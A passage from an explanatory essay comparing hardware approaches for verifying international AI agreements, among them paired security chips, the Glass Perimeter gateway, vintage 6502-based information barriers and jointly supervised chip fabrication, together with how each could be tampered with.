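Protecting the comparing part is harder. The host keeps the device in its own building, so it could cut the wire that triggers the lock or replace the rival's chip with one that always agrees with its own. The device therefore needs an enclosure that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting two enclosures from different blocs, so that an intruder has to defeat both. The two sides would also have to assemble the device together, since either could tamper with it before the enclosures were closed.

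Secret keys cause another difficulty, because two chips that produce identical signatures need the same key, and either could leak it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes a device that avoids this problem using 120 commercial security chips. Each chip in a group holds only a share of the key, and the chips produce a signature together. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group has not been compromised. This suits two rivals well, because each can supply a chip that it trusts. But the rivals would also have to work together to set up the device properly.

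A corrupt chip can also force a mismatch by giving a wrong answer. If a mismatch locks the AI chips as well, the United States could use its security chip to shut down Chinese data centres in a crisis. It could then blame the Chinese chip, because the mismatch would not show which chip was wrong. The device of Mavroudis and colleagues has a similar weakness, since a corrupt chip can stop taking part.

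Paired chips are good at preventing one side from lying, but they let either side stop the system by causing a mismatch. The two states could let the AI chips keep running for a few days after a mismatch while inspectors investigate, but a host could then force mismatches to get time without monitoring. A third chip from a neutral country could settle disagreements by majority vote, though a false report would pass if two of the three makers worked together.

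### Chips from before anyone planned to cheat

A host that builds its own measuring device can design one "that always gives you a green light", Alexander Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). He and Moritz Kütt tried to avoid this by building an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a simple chip has little room for a hidden switch. They also think it implausible that anyone at the time could have rigged it to falsify a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have since photographed the whole circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors, so the chip's design is unusually well known.

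The device counts 262,144 gamma rays from an object, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the totals with those from a genuine warhead. This takes two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser tested it with small laboratory sources instead of warheads. They made 150 measurements of cobalt-60 and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the device clearly distinguished the two.

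They still needed two new circuit boards, one to power the detector and one to turn its signals into numbers. A trojan on either board could falsify the data before the old processor received them.

The 6502 runs at about a million clock cycles a second. Even if each chip could process a byte in every cycle, which it can't, 100,000 of them would be needed to keep up with a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second. The 6502 could handle smaller jobs, and might be a good part for comparing a few thousand hashes a day in the audit room.

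Manufacturers may have made as many as ten billion 6502s and still produce them, but a new 6502 lacks the advantage of age. Inspectors would have to confirm that an old one was genuine, since a saboteur could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking the circuit with X-ray microscopes or finding a way to confirm the chip's age. The 6502's features are large enough to make checking its circuit far easier than checking a modern chip's. Once two states announced that they would rely on old chips, though, saboteurs would have a reason to tamper with the remaining stock.

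### How the alternatives compare with joint supervision

| Approach | What both sides must trust | What the host reveals | Performance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint supervision | The approved masks, the chain of custody and the checks on samples | The chip's layout, the yield and some knowledge of the process | Modest on an old process; much higher only if the host opens a newer fab | Individual methods exist, but nobody has run such a line |
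| Glass Perimeter | Optical parts, physical security and exact repetition | Hashes outside the building; sampled data and models inside the audit room | Should keep up with traffic at the edge of a data centre | Many parts are on sale; the whole system is untested |
| Paired chips | The comparing part, the enclosures and joint assembly | The shared specification, but no process secrets | Limited by the slower chip | Mavroudis and colleagues built a related device; no version for AI exists |
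| Vintage chips | The chips' age and design, and any newer parts around them | Almost nothing about modern chipmaking | About a million cycles a second | Tested on laboratory sources, not warheads or AI |

The Glass Perimeter protects a fab's process secrets, but it puts a rival's computers in the same building as the host's AI models. A state that cares more about its models than its older chip processes might prefer joint supervision. The Glass Perimeter also adds the expense of guards and a gateway at every data centre, whereas one supervised plant could supply many data centres. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

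He has the better case if an agreement has to start soon, because optical parts and network equipment are already on sale and a supervised chip line would take much longer to set up. Harack and colleagues also think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### What would still need one trusted chip?

Defenders of supervised fabrication can point out that the Glass Perimeter mainly controls what leaves a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway does not directly prevent undeclared work inside. Monitoring the fast connections between AI chips would help, as would circuits built into the chips. Baker and colleagues expect built-in features to give the clearest view of what AI chips are doing and, eventually, the smallest margins of error, but both sides would have to trust those circuits.

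This is a strong argument for such circuits, but they would be part of leading AI chips, which are made in the plants where joint supervision would be hardest. A separate monitoring chip from an older plant would be easier to supervise, though it would detect less.

Some AI hardware, such as the chips in a drone or a ship, will never sit behind a guarded perimeter with foreign inspectors and an audit room. A small verification chip could travel with the hardware, but it would also need an enclosure that the host could not open unnoticed. Cankaya doubts that any such enclosure will hold against a capable state in the near future without guards. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons, so a trusted chip would solve only part of the problem.

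States without their own chip plants have a simpler reason to want a jointly supervised line, because they would otherwise have to rely on another country's computers in the audit room. They might reasonably trust a chip whose production the United States and China had both supervised, since the two would be unlikely to plant a trojan together.

A supervised plant could also make the few shared components that the alternatives need, such as the part that compares paired chips and the electronics that detect tampering with an enclosure. These can be small and slow, so an old manufacturing process would be enough. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains would add protection to their gateway, though it does not depend on them.
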